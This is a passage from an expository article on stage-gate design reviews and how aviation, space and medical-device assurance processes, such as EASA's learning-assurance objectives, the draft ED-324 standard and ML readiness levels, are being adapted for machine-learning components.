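# Stage-gate design reviews for machine-learning systems

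## What a design review decides, and what changes when behaviour is learned

A design review is a formal examination of an engineering design by a panel that includes people from outside the design team. Spacecraft, weapons and medical devices each go through a series of reviews between the first statement of need and delivery. At each review, the panel compares the work so far with the project's goals, and someone then decides whether the project may continue. Managers call this a stage-gate or phase-gate process. It developed around products that people specified in writing and then built to the specification. In machine learning, a program produces a component by adjusting a set of numbers until they fit a large collection of examples. Those examples determine how the component behaves more than any document does.

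### Stages, gates and baselines

A stage is a stretch of work with a defined output, such as a set of requirements or a detailed design. Each stage ends with a gate, the decision to go ahead, go ahead with conditions, rework or stop. Exit criteria are the conditions, fixed in advance, that the project must meet to pass the gate. A baseline is the version of the requirements, design or data that the panel approves and places under change control, which means that any later change needs formal approval.

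NASA sets out this process in unusual detail in *NPR 7123.1D*, its systems engineering requirements, which it lists as current until July 2028. The review and the gate are separate events. A board examines the technical work and reports its findings. Then, at a "key decision point", a designated official called the Decision Authority determines whether the project is ready for its next phase. NASA calls exit criteria "success criteria" and pairs them with entrance criteria, the minimum a project must have done before the board meets. The state of the work therefore triggers a review, rather than the calendar date. NASA's software engineering handbook uses "exit criteria" in a slightly different sense, to mean the decisions and actions that must be complete before a review counts as over.

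Once a document is baselined, any update needs the same formal approval as the original. The document may still be unfinished, but the next team can rely on it. People writing test procedures, for example, can count on a requirement staying the same from one month to the next.

To close a review, NASA requires a board report, agreement on how to handle every written comment from the reviewers, and a memo signed by the Decision Authority. Engineers with "technical authority", who are funded outside the project, must also agree to how the comments are handled. Several of the closing conditions can be met with a timely plan instead of a finished fix, even for disputes between the project and the board. In practice, many projects pass reviews this way, with a list of work still to finish.

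### The usual sequence

Imagine a driverless cart that carries parts around a warehouse and must stop for people. Five reviews would mark its progress.

At the system requirements review, the panel examines statements of what the cart must do, for instance that it must stop at least one metre short of a person in its path. NASA asks for each requirement to be quantitative, unambiguous, individually verifiable and traceable to a higher-level goal. The panel asks whether the requirements answer the customer's need and whether the project can plausibly meet them. Approval freezes the requirements. A further review often freezes the architecture, which is how the system is divided into parts and how the requirements are shared among them.

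Next, at the preliminary design review, the team shows that a design, still on paper, can meet all the requirements at acceptable risk. If it passes, detailed design can begin. At NASA, the panel freezes the plans for integrating the parts and for verification and validation at this point, but the design itself stays preliminary. Verification proves that the product complies with its requirements, and validation proves that it does the job people wanted it for.

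American defence projects freeze more at this stage. The Defense Acquisition University (DAU) trains the Pentagon's buyers. Under the guidance collected in its *Preliminary Design Review (PDR)*, the review establishes an "allocated baseline". This baseline is complete only when the team has broken down every system-level requirement, assigned the parts to the lowest-level hardware and software items, and recorded how it will verify each part. For the cart, the team would divide the stopping distance into limits, in milliseconds, for the camera, for recognising a person and for the brakes.

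At the critical design review, the panel freezes the detailed design and clears the team to build. This is usually what engineers mean by a "design freeze". NASA's criteria for this review include adequate margins, complete verification plans and a comprehensive approach to testing.

At the test readiness review, the panel checks that the test article, facility, staff and procedures are ready, and that the article's exact configuration is recorded and controlled. It does not approve a design. Without the configuration check, a test result might belong to a version of the cart that no longer exists.

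The acceptance review comes last. The panel examines the test results and the documentation of the cart as built, and decides whether the customer should take it. Earlier panels could accept items marked "to be determined" if there was a plan to settle them, but the team must have resolved them by acceptance. The tests and analyses must also indicate that the system will perform properly in its operating environment, a criterion that causes problems later.

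The names of the reviews differ a little between organisations. DAU's *Technical Reviews and Risk Assessments* adds a production readiness review and a physical configuration audit, in which examiners compare a manufactured item with its design documents. The Space and Missile Systems Center's *Technical Reviews and Audits for Systems, Equipment and Computer Software* (2009), a US Air Force standard, has much the same series and is presented as an update of an older military standard, MIL-STD-1521B. The order is the same everywhere because each frozen item is the standard for judging the next. Reviewers check the design against the requirements, the built article against the design, and the test against the article on record. Checking these links instead of re-examining everything also allows a dozen people to judge a machine that took hundreds to build.

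### Where the law demands a review

Design reviews are compulsory for many medical devices. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Quality Management System Regulation*, the present version of the US rule took effect on 2 February 2026. It replaces most of the agency's own text with an international standard, ISO 13485. As of October 2026, *Requirements for a quality management system* in eCFR, the US government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations, requires makers of all class II and class III devices to follow the standard's Clause 7.3 on design and development, which includes design review. The requirement also covers a few devices in class I, the lowest-risk class, including surgeons' gloves, suction catheters and any device "automated with computer software". A learned component runs as software, so a device that relies on one to work is very unlikely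 to fall outside the rule.

The clause requires fairly little. Tartal summarises it in *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a set of FDA training slides: an appropriate team reviews the design at suitable stages, judges whether the results can meet the requirements, proposes actions, and records its judgement and the proposed actions. His example is a device that has to be "portable", which the firm defines as weighing 3 lb, give or take 1 lb. During the review, the team realises that lifeguards and the Coast Guard will carry the device at sea along with their other equipment. This leads to a new requirement that the device fit into a specified emergency bag. The design had met its original requirement, but that requirement was inadequate. The team could see this because the requirement was a single line that anyone who knew about lifeguards could read and object to.

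Tartal also cites an FDA study which concluded that adequate design controls might have prevented 44 per cent of voluntary recalls between 1983 and 1989. The figure is the regulator's own judgement in hindsight, and design controls cover much more than reviews, but it explains why Congress gave the FDA power over design in 1990.

FDA's old regulation required every design review to include someone with no direct responsibility for the stage under review. In *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), the agency agreed with commenters that the new text drops this explicit requirement. The standard calls for representatives of the functions concerned and "other specialist personnel", and the manufacturer picks them. FDA still considers the contribution of independent review important, but for American device makers, including an independent reviewer is now more a matter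 of good practice than of explicit rule.

### How training produces a component

The cart might have a part that must report from a camera image whether a person is in the way. To build it, the team collects images rather than writing rules for what a person looks like. Human annotators give each image a label, which is either "person" or "no person" or, in more demanding versions, a box drawn around every person. An image and its label together make one example.

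The component is a fixed formula containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. An image enters as a grid of brightness values. The formula multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, replaces negative sums with zero and hands the results to another layer that does the same, until a single number comes out, which the team reads as the probability that a person is there. At the start the weights are random and the output is worthless. The training program then runs a batch of examples through the formula and computes the loss, a measure of how far the outputs lie from the labels. For every weight it works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and it shifts the weight accordingly:

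new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss for that weight

After many rounds, the outputs mostly agree with the labels, and training stops. The team now has a file of numbers. The code around them is short and general, and given X-rays instead of warehouse photographs, it could have produced a tumour detector.

Teams divide their examples into three sets. Training data sets the weights. Tuning data serves to choose between candidate models, for example between a larger and a smaller network, or between stopping earlier and later. Held-out test data stays out of reach during all of this and serves to judge the finished model. The third set is necessary because choosing is itself a way of fitting. Take twenty models that are all, in truth, right 90 per cent of the time, and score each on 1,000 tuning images. If their errors are independent, the best of them will typically show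 a score close to 92 per cent, by luck alone. (Machine-learning engineers often call tuning data the "validation set", which invites confusion on a review panel, where validation means proof that the product does its job.)

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, goes beyond the three-way split. Its committee wants a separate verification team to write its own data requirements and collect its own data. This extends the principle of having an outsider on the review panel to data collection.

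### What no longer holds

The requirement for the cart's speed limit is 1.2 metres per second. A programmer writes a line that compares the measured speed with 1.2, and a reviewer can check that line against the requirement. The person detector may have an equally precise requirement, such as detecting 99.9 per cent of people within ten metres. A panel can baseline that requirement, but the training program never takes it as an input. The National Academies write that each component in conventional design has a written functional specification, whereas "the specification for each learning component is a set of training examples".

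This specification always has gaps, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Engineers have to assume that an input between known examples will get an answer between theirs, and the committee warns that some learning algorithms do not readily behave that way. The committee also mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as critical evidence for bears. A requirements panel would have had nothing to object to, since no requirement mentioned snow. Ordinary software also departs from its requirements when it has a bug, but whoever finds the bug can point to the line of code that causes it.

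Traceability suffers for a related reason. NASA defines it as running both ways, from a requirement up to its parent and down to its children, and DAU's criteria for the preliminary design review call for a complete and consistent trace from the functional baseline to the allocated one. Software teams commonly extend the trace into the code. Tracing backwards is as useful as tracing forwards because it lets a reviewer question code that no requirement calls for. Reliance on snow is the kind of unrequested function that a backward trace is meant to catch. In a trained network, the trace stops at the component's boundary. The training examples all adjust the same shared weights, so the team cannot show the panel which weights implement "detect people who are crouching". Researchers can sometimes find parts of a network that respond to a particular thing, but finding them after training does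 not explain why they exist. The National Academies say that requirements tracing and code analysis "may not be sufficient", and that teams would have to rely more on interpretability, estimates of uncertainty and monitoring in operation.

Code coverage fails more completely for learned behaviour. Testers of conventional software measure how much of the code their tests have run. Statement coverage counts lines, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision. The instruction "if speed exceeds 1.2, cut power" has two outcomes. If no test drives the cart above 1.2, the coverage report will show that one outcome has never run, so the testers know which behaviour they have yet to try. Aviation software audits rely on such measures. If the testers run the person detector on one photograph of an empty aisle, the program multiplies, adds and replaces negative sums with zero, executing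 every line of its code. Statement coverage is then 100 per cent, even though the testers have yet to show the detector a person. Branch coverage hardly helps, because the only decision in the code is whether a sum is negative, and a single image will produce both outcomes.

Testers could instead count which units inside the network have produced a non-zero value at some point during testing. This is a more relevant measure, but units act in combination, and a hundred of them allow up to 2^100 patterns of on and off, or about 10^30. The coverage that matters is of the conditions the cart will meet, such as lighting, clothing, posture and clutter, and it can't be determined from the code. The National Academies say that verification of such components has to rely on testing, and they include coverage of these conditions in that testing.

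A trained model can be frozen at a review, because it does not change by itself unless its designers let it go on learning in use. A team can store the weights in a file, put the file under change control, and expect the same answer to the same image a year later. Improving the model is harder. Suppose tests show that the detector misses people who are crouching. In conventional code, a programmer changes five lines, a reviewer reads them, and the testers repeat the tests for whatever those lines affect. With the detector, the team adds 2,000 images of crouching people and trains again, and almost every weight changes. The new model will probably do better on crouching people, but it may do worse on something the old one passed, and comparing the two files won't show where. Even retraining on identical data from different random starting values gives different weights, and two such models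 can score alike in testing but behave differently in use, a problem called underspecification. A review therefore has to treat each retrained model as a new component.

The medical rule, as Tartal summarises it, requires the manufacturer to review a design change, verify or validate it as appropriate, and approve it before putting it into effect. Taken literally, this means reviewing and testing the system again after each retraining. Yet the National Academies treat retraining as a duty wherever a system will encounter things its designers did not foresee. Someone has to notice a new kind of vehicle or a new disease, collect data on it and retrain the system, a process the committee calls an "outer loop". Both demands are reasonable, but a project that retrains every month and convenes a review panel once a year cannot satisfy both.

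### What a gate now has to settle

The reviews of the cart's brakes and battery stay the same. For the learned part, a panel faces four questions that panels in the old sequence either answered along the way or never had to ask. Do the requirements specify precisely enough what the component must do, now that they no longer produce its behaviour? Do the data cover the conditions of use, and are the labels right? How much evidence from testing is enough? The acceptance criterion matters here because, as the National Academies find, the validity of learned components rests partly on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment. Finally, who decides on the first model and on every retrained one after it?

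Engineers have proposed four broad answers. The first is to keep the established reviews and add objectives for learning, so that data and training pass through the same gates as requirements and code. The second is to grade the component on a scale of readiness levels for machine learning, with a review before each step up. The third is to have the panel judge a safety case instead of working through a checklist. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The fourth is to replace the one-off gate with checks that run at every retraining and continue after release.

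## Keeping the established reviews and adding objectives for learning

Most of an aircraft with a learned component is still designed from written requirements, including its brakes, hydraulics and flight controls, and the existing reviews suit these parts. Even the learned component relies on a processor, a camera and wiring, which can fail in familiar ways. Aviation and space bodies therefore want to keep the reviews they have and add objectives only where training makes a difference. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft designs in Europe, takes a narrow view of that difference. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) wrote that passing requirements down from the system to its parts may not fully describe how a learned component behaves.

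The established process also includes a safety assessment that does not depend on understanding the component. For a network that finds the runway in a camera image and shows pilots where it is, engineers ask what would happen if it placed the runway two hundred metres too far to the left. The answer is the same whether a programmer's mistake or a gap in the training data caused the error. A team that set up a separate process for machine learning would have to recreate this assessment, and the result would probably be worse.

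There is also a commercial argument for a common process. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note that American and European regulators traditionally accept each other's approvals because both rely on jointly written standards. They warn that without a common process, companies would have to certify the same component twice, which might cost too much for them to use machine learning at all. The three engineers work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so their employers would pay for any duplication.

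This approach assumes that engineers can separate the learned part from the rest of the system and treat the rest as before. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, an American and a European standards body, is drafting a standard on that assumption. In *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for American regulators, the committee writes, "Once deployed, an ML model is software". A team can number, test, accept or reject a frozen file of weights like any other program, but deciding whether to accept it is difficult, and the added objectives have to settle that.

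### Four audits of aviation software

Most civil aviation software follows DO-178C, a 2011 standard that EUROCAE publishes in Europe as ED-12C. It grades software by the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft: catastrophic at level A, hazardous at B, major at C, minor at D and none at E. A program must satisfy 71 objectives at level A, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. The regulator, or an engineer acting for it, traditionally checks compliance in four audits called stages of involvement, which come from regulators' practice rather than the text of the standard.

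The planning audit takes place before much work has been done. The auditor reads the plans for writing, testing and controlling the software and checks that they would satisfy every objective for the software's level. For the runway detector, the auditor would also need a plan for collecting data and training the network. That plan should already state the pass marks, because a team that chooses them after training will be tempted to set them to match the model's performance.

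The development audit usually follows when about half of the requirements, design and code are ready. The auditor picks a requirement and traces it to the lines that implement it, then picks some lines and traces them back to their requirements. With the runway detector, this tracing cannot continue inside the network. The auditor could instead pick a training image and trace it back to the flight that produced it, the annotation rule behind its label and the operating condition it represents. The auditor could also name a condition, such as a wet runway at dusk, and ask to see the images. An auditor can check these links as strictly as links through code, but they prove less. They show that the team supplied examples of wet runways at dusk, but the network may still have learned something else from them.

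At the verification audit, with about half of the testing done, the auditor examines test procedures, results and coverage. DO-178C requires testers to run every statement at level C. At level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Code coverage means almost nothing for a network, so the auditor would look at coverage of the operating conditions instead. The auditor would also want results for noisy or degraded images and proof that nobody used the held-out test data during development.

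At the final audit, the auditor compares the delivered software with the version that passed its tests and reviews the list of known problems. For a learned component, the delivered version includes the weights and the surrounding processing code, and the records should identify the exact data sets used to produce the weights. The auditor also needs evidence that the network produces the same outputs on the aircraft's computer as on the machines where the team trained it.

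Many of the problems with learned components arise only at the higher assurance levels. At level D, DO-178C has no objective for structural coverage or for tracing source code to detailed requirements. A neural network can't provide this evidence, but an advisory function at level D doesn't need it, so little is lost when a network replaces the function's code.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left arm runs down from system requirements to detailed design, the team builds the product at the bottom, and the right arm runs back up through tests at each level. The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, extends the V into a W. The first V produces a trained model, and the second turns that model into a version that can run on an aircraft. Conventional components go through the usual V in parallel.

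The team first derives requirements for the learned component from those of the system, in the usual way. It also defines the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the component is meant to work. For the runway detector, these would include visibility, the height of the sun, the angle of approach and camera blur caused by vibration. Each condition has a range, and the ranges may depend on one another. Further requirements cover where the data come from, how accurate the labels must be and how independent the data sets must be from one another. Experts in the aircraft system and in machine learning review all this before anyone relies on it.

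Next the team collects, labels and cleans the data and divides them into training, validation and test sets. It sets the rules for training, trains and tunes the model and, at the middle peak of the W, runs it on the test set.

A poor result at this point is harder to recover from than in conventional software, where a programmer can fix a bug and run the same test again. EASA warns that if the team goes back to improve the data or the training, it may have to build a new test set, because it has used the old one to guide development. A project therefore needs several independent test sets, or a great deal of confidence, before it reaches this review.

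The second dip is closer to ordinary software engineering. The team freezes the model, removes whatever served only for training, and converts the rest to run on the aircraft's computer. EASA calls the result the inference model. The team runs it on the test data again, explains any differences, and installs it with its sensors. Finally, the team looks back over the data and the training to confirm that its checks were complete, and uses conventional methods to verify that the component meets its requirements.

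EASA calls the whole effort learning assurance, which it defines as the "planned and systematic actions used to substantiate, at an adequate level of confidence", that the team has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must therefore meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, work on previously unseen data (generalisation) and tolerate disturbances (robustness). The definition closely follows conventional development assurance, which also aims to find errors in a process. The generalisation requirement is new and causes most of the difficulties with this approach.

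### What the data have to satisfy

EASA numbers its objectives, using the prefix DM for data management and LM for learning management. Objective DM-07 requires the company to verify its data throughout the process. EASA suggests ways to check the data for completeness, representativeness, accuracy, traceability and independence.

To check completeness, the team can divide the operational design domain into boxes and count the examples in each. This works well with three or four conditions. With ten conditions, each divided into ten ranges, there are 10^10 boxes, and no flight-test programme will fill them. For evaluating the trained model's performance, EASA expects coverage of all pairs of conditions. On the usual reading of pairwise testing, ten conditions make 45 pairs with 100 combinations each, or 4,500 combinations, and a single image covers 45 of them. A team can manage that, but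 pairwise coverage may miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as low sun, a wet surface and worn paint.

Data are representative when they occur in the right proportions. For simple quantities such as altitude or time of day, ordinary statistical tests can compare the data set with the conditions aircraft meet in service, if those conditions are known. EASA admits that this may be too shallow for images, since nobody can codify every possible background. One alternative is to build a program that estimates whether a set of images belongs to the domain, but that program also needs checking.

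Accuracy covers errors in the source records, mistakes by annotators, and bias from collecting everything in one place or with a camera unlike the one on the aircraft. For traceability, the company must show how it derived each data set from its sources, and that it could repeat every operation. For independence, EASA requires that the test set in safety-related applications share no data points with the training or tuning set. Taken literally, this rule is weak for video, because two frames a thirtieth of a second apart are different data points but almost the same picture. A review panel would do better to require test data from separate flights, and preferably separate airports.

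Objective DM-08 requires the company to examine the data again after the model is finished. It must reassess the operational design domain, recheck all three data sets against their requirements and confirm that the test data cover the whole domain. EASA's reason is that the team can finish verifying the data only after it has successfully verified the model on the aircraft's hardware. This makes it harder to treat approved data as a fixed baseline, because a panel may approve the data in spring and learn in autumn, from the model's failures, that a whole class of runway was missing.

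### What training has to satisfy

Most of the conditions for training come under objective LM-02. Before training begins, the company writes down which family of models it will use and how it will choose among them, how it will set the starting weights, and how the loss relates to the performance that matters in flight. It also sets acceptable levels for error, stability and robustness, and states the performance it expects on each of the three data sets. A panel can review these conditions like any other exit criteria. EASA also requires the company to confirm that the system can't go on learning in operation.

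Objective LM-03 concerns the computers and software used for training. If the company wants to rely on them without checking their output, it must first qualify them, which means showing that they work correctly. Few companies will want to try, because training software contains millions of lines of third-party code. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would prefer companies to rely on the training environment as little as possible and concentrate on verifying the frozen model.

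Under LM-04, the company must give a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how much worse the model could do in service than in development. Under LM-05, the company keeps the curves that show how the error fell during training, along with the model's score on the tuning data. If the error keeps falling on the training data while it rises on the tuning data, a reviewer can tell that the model is memorising its examples.

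LM-06 covers changes that a team makes after training to fit the model into a small computer. Engineers may delete weights that seem to contribute little, or store each weight with fewer digits. These changes often barely affect the average score, but they can alter the model's answer in rare cases. The company has to document them and assess their effect on the model's behaviour. EASA also requires it to put the data sets and the tools that transformed them under configuration control, so that an investigator can later establish what produced the model on board.

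### The draft industry standard

EASA's concept paper states what a company should achieve, but leaves much of the method open. The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on a common method since 2019. Its draft, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America, also follows a W-shaped process. The draft's central idea is the machine-learning constituent, which is one or more models and the data processing they need to run, "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes".

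A network that outputs four numbers between zero and one can't by itself satisfy a requirement to place the runway within three metres, but it can when combined with code that crops the image beforehand and converts the numbers into distances afterwards. The committee therefore attaches requirements to the constituent, which includes both the network and this code. Engineers continue to use the existing standards for aircraft systems above the constituent, and they use DO-178C and its hardware equivalent below it to put the finished model on a computer. The committee presents this as a merit, writing that the draft does not disturb the existing system of standards.

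The first issue covers only supervised learning, in which every training example has a label, and only models that stay fixed after training. It goes no higher than assurance level C. A company must begin with the usual hazard assessment, and it can't use the standard if the result is level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on even initial guidance for those levels. The committee has left information security and human factors to later work.

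EASA sets nearly the same limit. Its concept paper bars learned components from levels A and B, and it confines unsupervised learning (learning without labels) to level D. The two documents differ on air traffic control, where ground software has its own scale. The draft standard allows learned components at level 2 of that scale, but EASA excludes them from levels 1 and 2. A supplier of air traffic systems could therefore follow the draft standard in full and still fall outside what EASA said it would accept.

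The committee received about 1,800 comments in a ballot that ended in April 2025, and that August it was aiming to publish in June 2026. The target has since moved to 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page, which still lists the document as a draft. The committee's supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027, so the first companies to apply the standard may have to work without them.

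### Writing the rules first, or starting from a case

European and American regulators agree on the gap but differ on how to begin. EASA is writing general rules first and will then apply them to each part of aviation. On 10 November 2025 it published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. In Halldale's aviation training article *Navigating the Runway*, the agency explains that the proposal limits how critical a learned system may be at first and prohibits learning in operation. Companies may update a model only by retraining it on the ground and putting the new version through a controlled change process.

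A planned second proposal would connect these general rules to the existing regulations for particular domains, such as aircraft or aerodromes. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) gave 2026 as the year for it. At the end of May 2026, it was not on EASA's running list of draft rules, *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that it was still to come on 10 September, and that EASA had not yet responded to comments on the first proposal, whose comment period closed in March. Meanwhile, in June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its guidance, the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward, and systems that operate with no human present.

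EASA can agree special conditions for a single project on the basis of the concept paper, so companies don't have to wait for the rules. Even so, the first approvals seem to be late. In *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, Dubois (2024) reported that, according to the head of EASA's AI programme, its framework would make it possible in 2025 to certify a system that assists a human operator. Bezzecchi and colleagues also expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. In September 2026, EASA's list of recent results for the Asian and Pacific regulators included concept papers, the rule proposal and research projects, but no approved system.

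The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from individual applications. A company proposes a learned function under the existing rules. Where those rules don't fit, the company and the FAA negotiate a way to show compliance and record it in a document called an issue paper. The FAA intends to generalise once it has seen several cases.

Collins Aerospace went through this with a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs a lot of computing power. Collins and the FAA deliberately chose a harmless function, since the pilots decide whether to follow the advice and the function is at level D. Collins first submitted a paper describing the network, its operational design domain, training data, training procedure and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on what evidence would satisfy the rules, and the FAA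 approved an issue paper that applies to several categories of equipment. The FAA did not relax any requirements because the network was only a small part of a larger system.

The three people who describe this project, one of whom works for Collins, call it a "valuable pathfinder". It showed that a company and a regulator can agree on evidence for a neural network without new rules. But approval of a method of compliance comes before approval of a product, and this is among the easiest cases. Because the network replaces an existing algorithm, Collins should be able to compute the right answer for almost any input and check the network's output against it. It could also generate any amount of training data without annotators or doubtful labels. A runway detector has no such algorithm to check against, so the agreement offers little guidance on the data problems that take up much of EASA's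 concept paper.

More basically, the FAA also thinks the draft standard puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the resulting model. It wants companies to write requirements for measurable properties of each model, including its precision, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then to show that the deployed system meets them. There is a good argument for this, because underspecification means that a reviewer who has inspected only the process doesn't know how the model on the aircraft will behave. But the measurements depend on test data, and the process records show whether those data are complete, correctly labelled and new to the model. Reviewers will need both the measurements and the records, and the dispute is mainly about which should matter more.

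EASA is more concerned about timing. It wants the standard to be ready in time to support its rules, and to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic systems. If the standard is late, EASA will have to finish its rules without an agreed method to support them, and companies will keep negotiating project by project, much as they do in the United States.

### Space projects and a review for data

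European space projects pass through much the same reviews as NASA's, and the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) maintains their standards. It issued a handbook on machine learning in November 2024. ECSS handbooks are advisory, unlike its standards, so a review panel can refer to this one but can't fail a project for ignoring it.

ECSS (2024) borrows a good deal from aviation, including EASA's classification of AI techniques and a diagram of the development cycle from the joint committee's earlier work. Before about fifty pages of technical guidelines, the handbook discusses whether AI is worth using at all and whether to choose a data-driven method or a conventional one. That question belongs at the first review of a project, because the team will already have paid for its data by the critical design review.

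A technical note from the European Space Agency suggests a further addition, a Data Readiness Review. It would fit well into the usual sequence after the project has fixed its requirements and before the main training run. A test readiness review prevents a team from spending money on a test with the wrong equipment, and a data review could likewise prevent a team from training on data that nobody has examined. The panel could look at the labels, the origin of the data and the separation of the test set, and then put the approved data under change control.

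A panel at that point could not establish that the data are sufficient, because some gaps show up only when a trained model fails, which is the reason behind EASA's DM-08. If project managers treat the Data Readiness Review as final, they will resist reopening the data just when they most need to. The review would work better as a gate that the project expects to pass at least twice. For space missions, data from the real environment may also not exist before launch. The model for a comet mission's camera will have been trained on simulations and pictures of other comets, and the panel will have to judge how closely those resemble the destination.

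### Objectives that nobody can yet check

An auditor can verify some of EASA's objectives by reading the file, for example to check that it contains the training curves. Others, such as performance, stability and robustness, need experiments. A few cannot yet be met for the networks that companies most want to use. EASA acknowledges that generalisation bounds for large networks are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data. It also accepts that judging whether data are complete takes extensive expert work in each case, and that mathematical proofs of robustness so far cover only small regions around particular inputs.

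EASA's treatment of ready-made models raises a similar problem. Many teams start from a network that someone else has trained, and EASA asks them to identify the functions they don't need and prepare to deactivate them. Programmers do this routinely with conventional code. In a network, functions share weights, so a team can block an output but can rarely remove the computation that produces it.

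Relying on experiments can be sound when engineers understand why the results hold. Engine makers test running engines by firing birds into them, and nobody expects a mathematical proof as well. They can extend the result to a slightly smaller bird because they understand the mechanics of the impact. The National Academies warns that learned components may not behave smoothly between known examples, so engineers may not be able to extend test results for them in the same way. A component that performs well in a thousand tests on a dry runway and a thousand on a wet one could still fail on a damp one. The objection to relying on experiments is strongest for the objectives that require a company to cover the whole operational design domain, because the company has to infer from the conditions it tested how the component will behave in all the others.

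The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, would go further. It told Halldale that systems whose processing people can't understand or track are unsuitable for aviation. Most image-recognition networks would fail that standard, whatever their test results. EASA is less strict. It wants companies to make the workings of these systems as understandable as practicable and to deal with the remaining risk by other means, such as a runtime guard, which is a conventional component that checks the learned one in operation.

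EASA's main reply is to cap criticality. It excludes levels A and B, citing the missing methods and the lack of in-service experience, and promises to revisit the limit as experience grows. This is reasonable, because if reviewers can't tell how often a component will be wrong, they should approve it only where the aircraft can tolerate its errors. The cap also means reviewers don't have to accept a document with the right title as proof that an objective has been met.

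However, the protection depends on an accurate hazard assessment. Boeing had rated unwanted activation of MCAS, a flight-control function on the 737 MAX, as "major" in normal flight, the severity that corresponds to level C. In 2018 and 2019, MCAS repeatedly forced down the noses of two airliners, and 346 people died. MCAS was conventional software that largely met its requirements, but the assumptions about how pilots would respond were wrong. A learned component at level C relies on the same kind of assumption, and pilots may find its failures harder to recognise because a network can make errors that no human observer would make.

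The cap also excludes many of the functions for which learning would be most valuable. A detector that helps pilots look for a runway may fit under level C. One that lands the aircraft in fog with nobody watching will not, so it has no route to approval yet under the existing reviews with added objectives, however good the network is.

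## Readiness levels written for machine learning

The reviews that aviation and space bodies want to keep all start from a requirement. Many machine-learning projects start instead from a method that worked on a public data set, or from someone else's trained model. The team can find out what it can sensibly require only by training a model and looking at the errors. A panel that meets before then has little to examine. It can approve a target of 99.9 per cent for the warehouse cart's person detector, but nobody knows whether meeting it will take a month or three years, or whether it is possible with that camera. Soundaramourty, Kilic and Chenchaiah (2026) estimate in *Five Fatal Assumptions* that going from 85 to 95 per cent accuracy often takes ten times the effort. They have no measurements to support the figure, but it is plausible that later gains take more effort, because the remaining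 errors tend to come from rare cases, which are the hardest to collect examples of.

Machine-learning teams also have to return to earlier stages. For example, a detector that did well on benchmark images may fail on footage from a real warehouse, so the team goes back to collecting data or tries a different kind of model. In a sequence written for hardware, that means reopening a baseline that a panel has already approved. This looks like a failure, which gives managers a reason to press on with a model that needs more research. A conventional panel also may not see results on real inputs until the tests near the end, long after the team has paid for its data and chosen its model. With gates written for machine learning, a panel could review results on real data much earlier and treat going back as an ordinary outcome.

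NASA's technology readiness levels only describe how far a technology has come, on a nine-step scale from basic principles to a system proven in operation. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems*, adapt the levels and add gates to them in a detailed scheme called Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels, or MLTRL. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021), a preprint with the same title, differs little from the later article. The group of fifteen includes people from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Nvidia, Microsoft Research and the University of Oxford. They consider NASA's own process "overkill" for most machine learning. They are equally critical of what they describe as the industry's default, in which a team takes a pretrained model, adjusts it on its own data and deploys it.

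### From an idea to real data

MLTRL has ten levels, numbered 0 to 9. A level can apply to a model, a data pipeline or a piece of software, and a system is only as ready as its least ready part. At the end of each level, the team presents its work against the requirements. The reviewers either pass the work or give the team a list of tasks, quantified where possible. They also go through an ethics checklist at every review, because the people on the panel keep changing.

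At level 0 the team has an idea and some mathematics, and the head of the lab is the only reviewer. At level 1 researchers run small experiments on a sample of data, which may be synthetic, and other members of the research team review the science. Lavin and colleagues accept untidy code at level 1 and even discourage full test coverage, but they want data sets and models versioned as well as code, because problems with reproducing old results become harder to fix later. Neither review needs an outsider, so both are closer to a lab meeting than to a NASA design review.

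Level 2 is the proof of principle. The team tests the method in a simulated setting or on public benchmark data, and writes a formal requirements document that states how it will check each requirement. The panel examines whether the results support the claims from the earlier levels and whether somebody else could reproduce those results. The first key decision is then whether to build a prototype, continue the research, or split the work and do both. At level 3, programmers improve the code until other people can work with it, and engineers from outside the research group join the panel.

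For a learned component, level 4 is probably the most important gate. The team must show the method working on real data from the intended use, with several data sets for each application, because simulated and benchmark data no longer suffice. The panel examines the quality, validity and availability of those data, along with privacy and security. Lavin and colleagues describe a meteor-detection project whose panel at this level included machine-learning researchers, engineers, astronomers and product managers. The team also changes how it scores the method. For the cart, it would replace the share of images classified correctly with a measure that a warehouse manager cares about, such as needless stops per shift. The key decision is whether to develop an application at all. Many projects pass the review and then wait for staff or money, or become part of something else.

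### From real data to deployment

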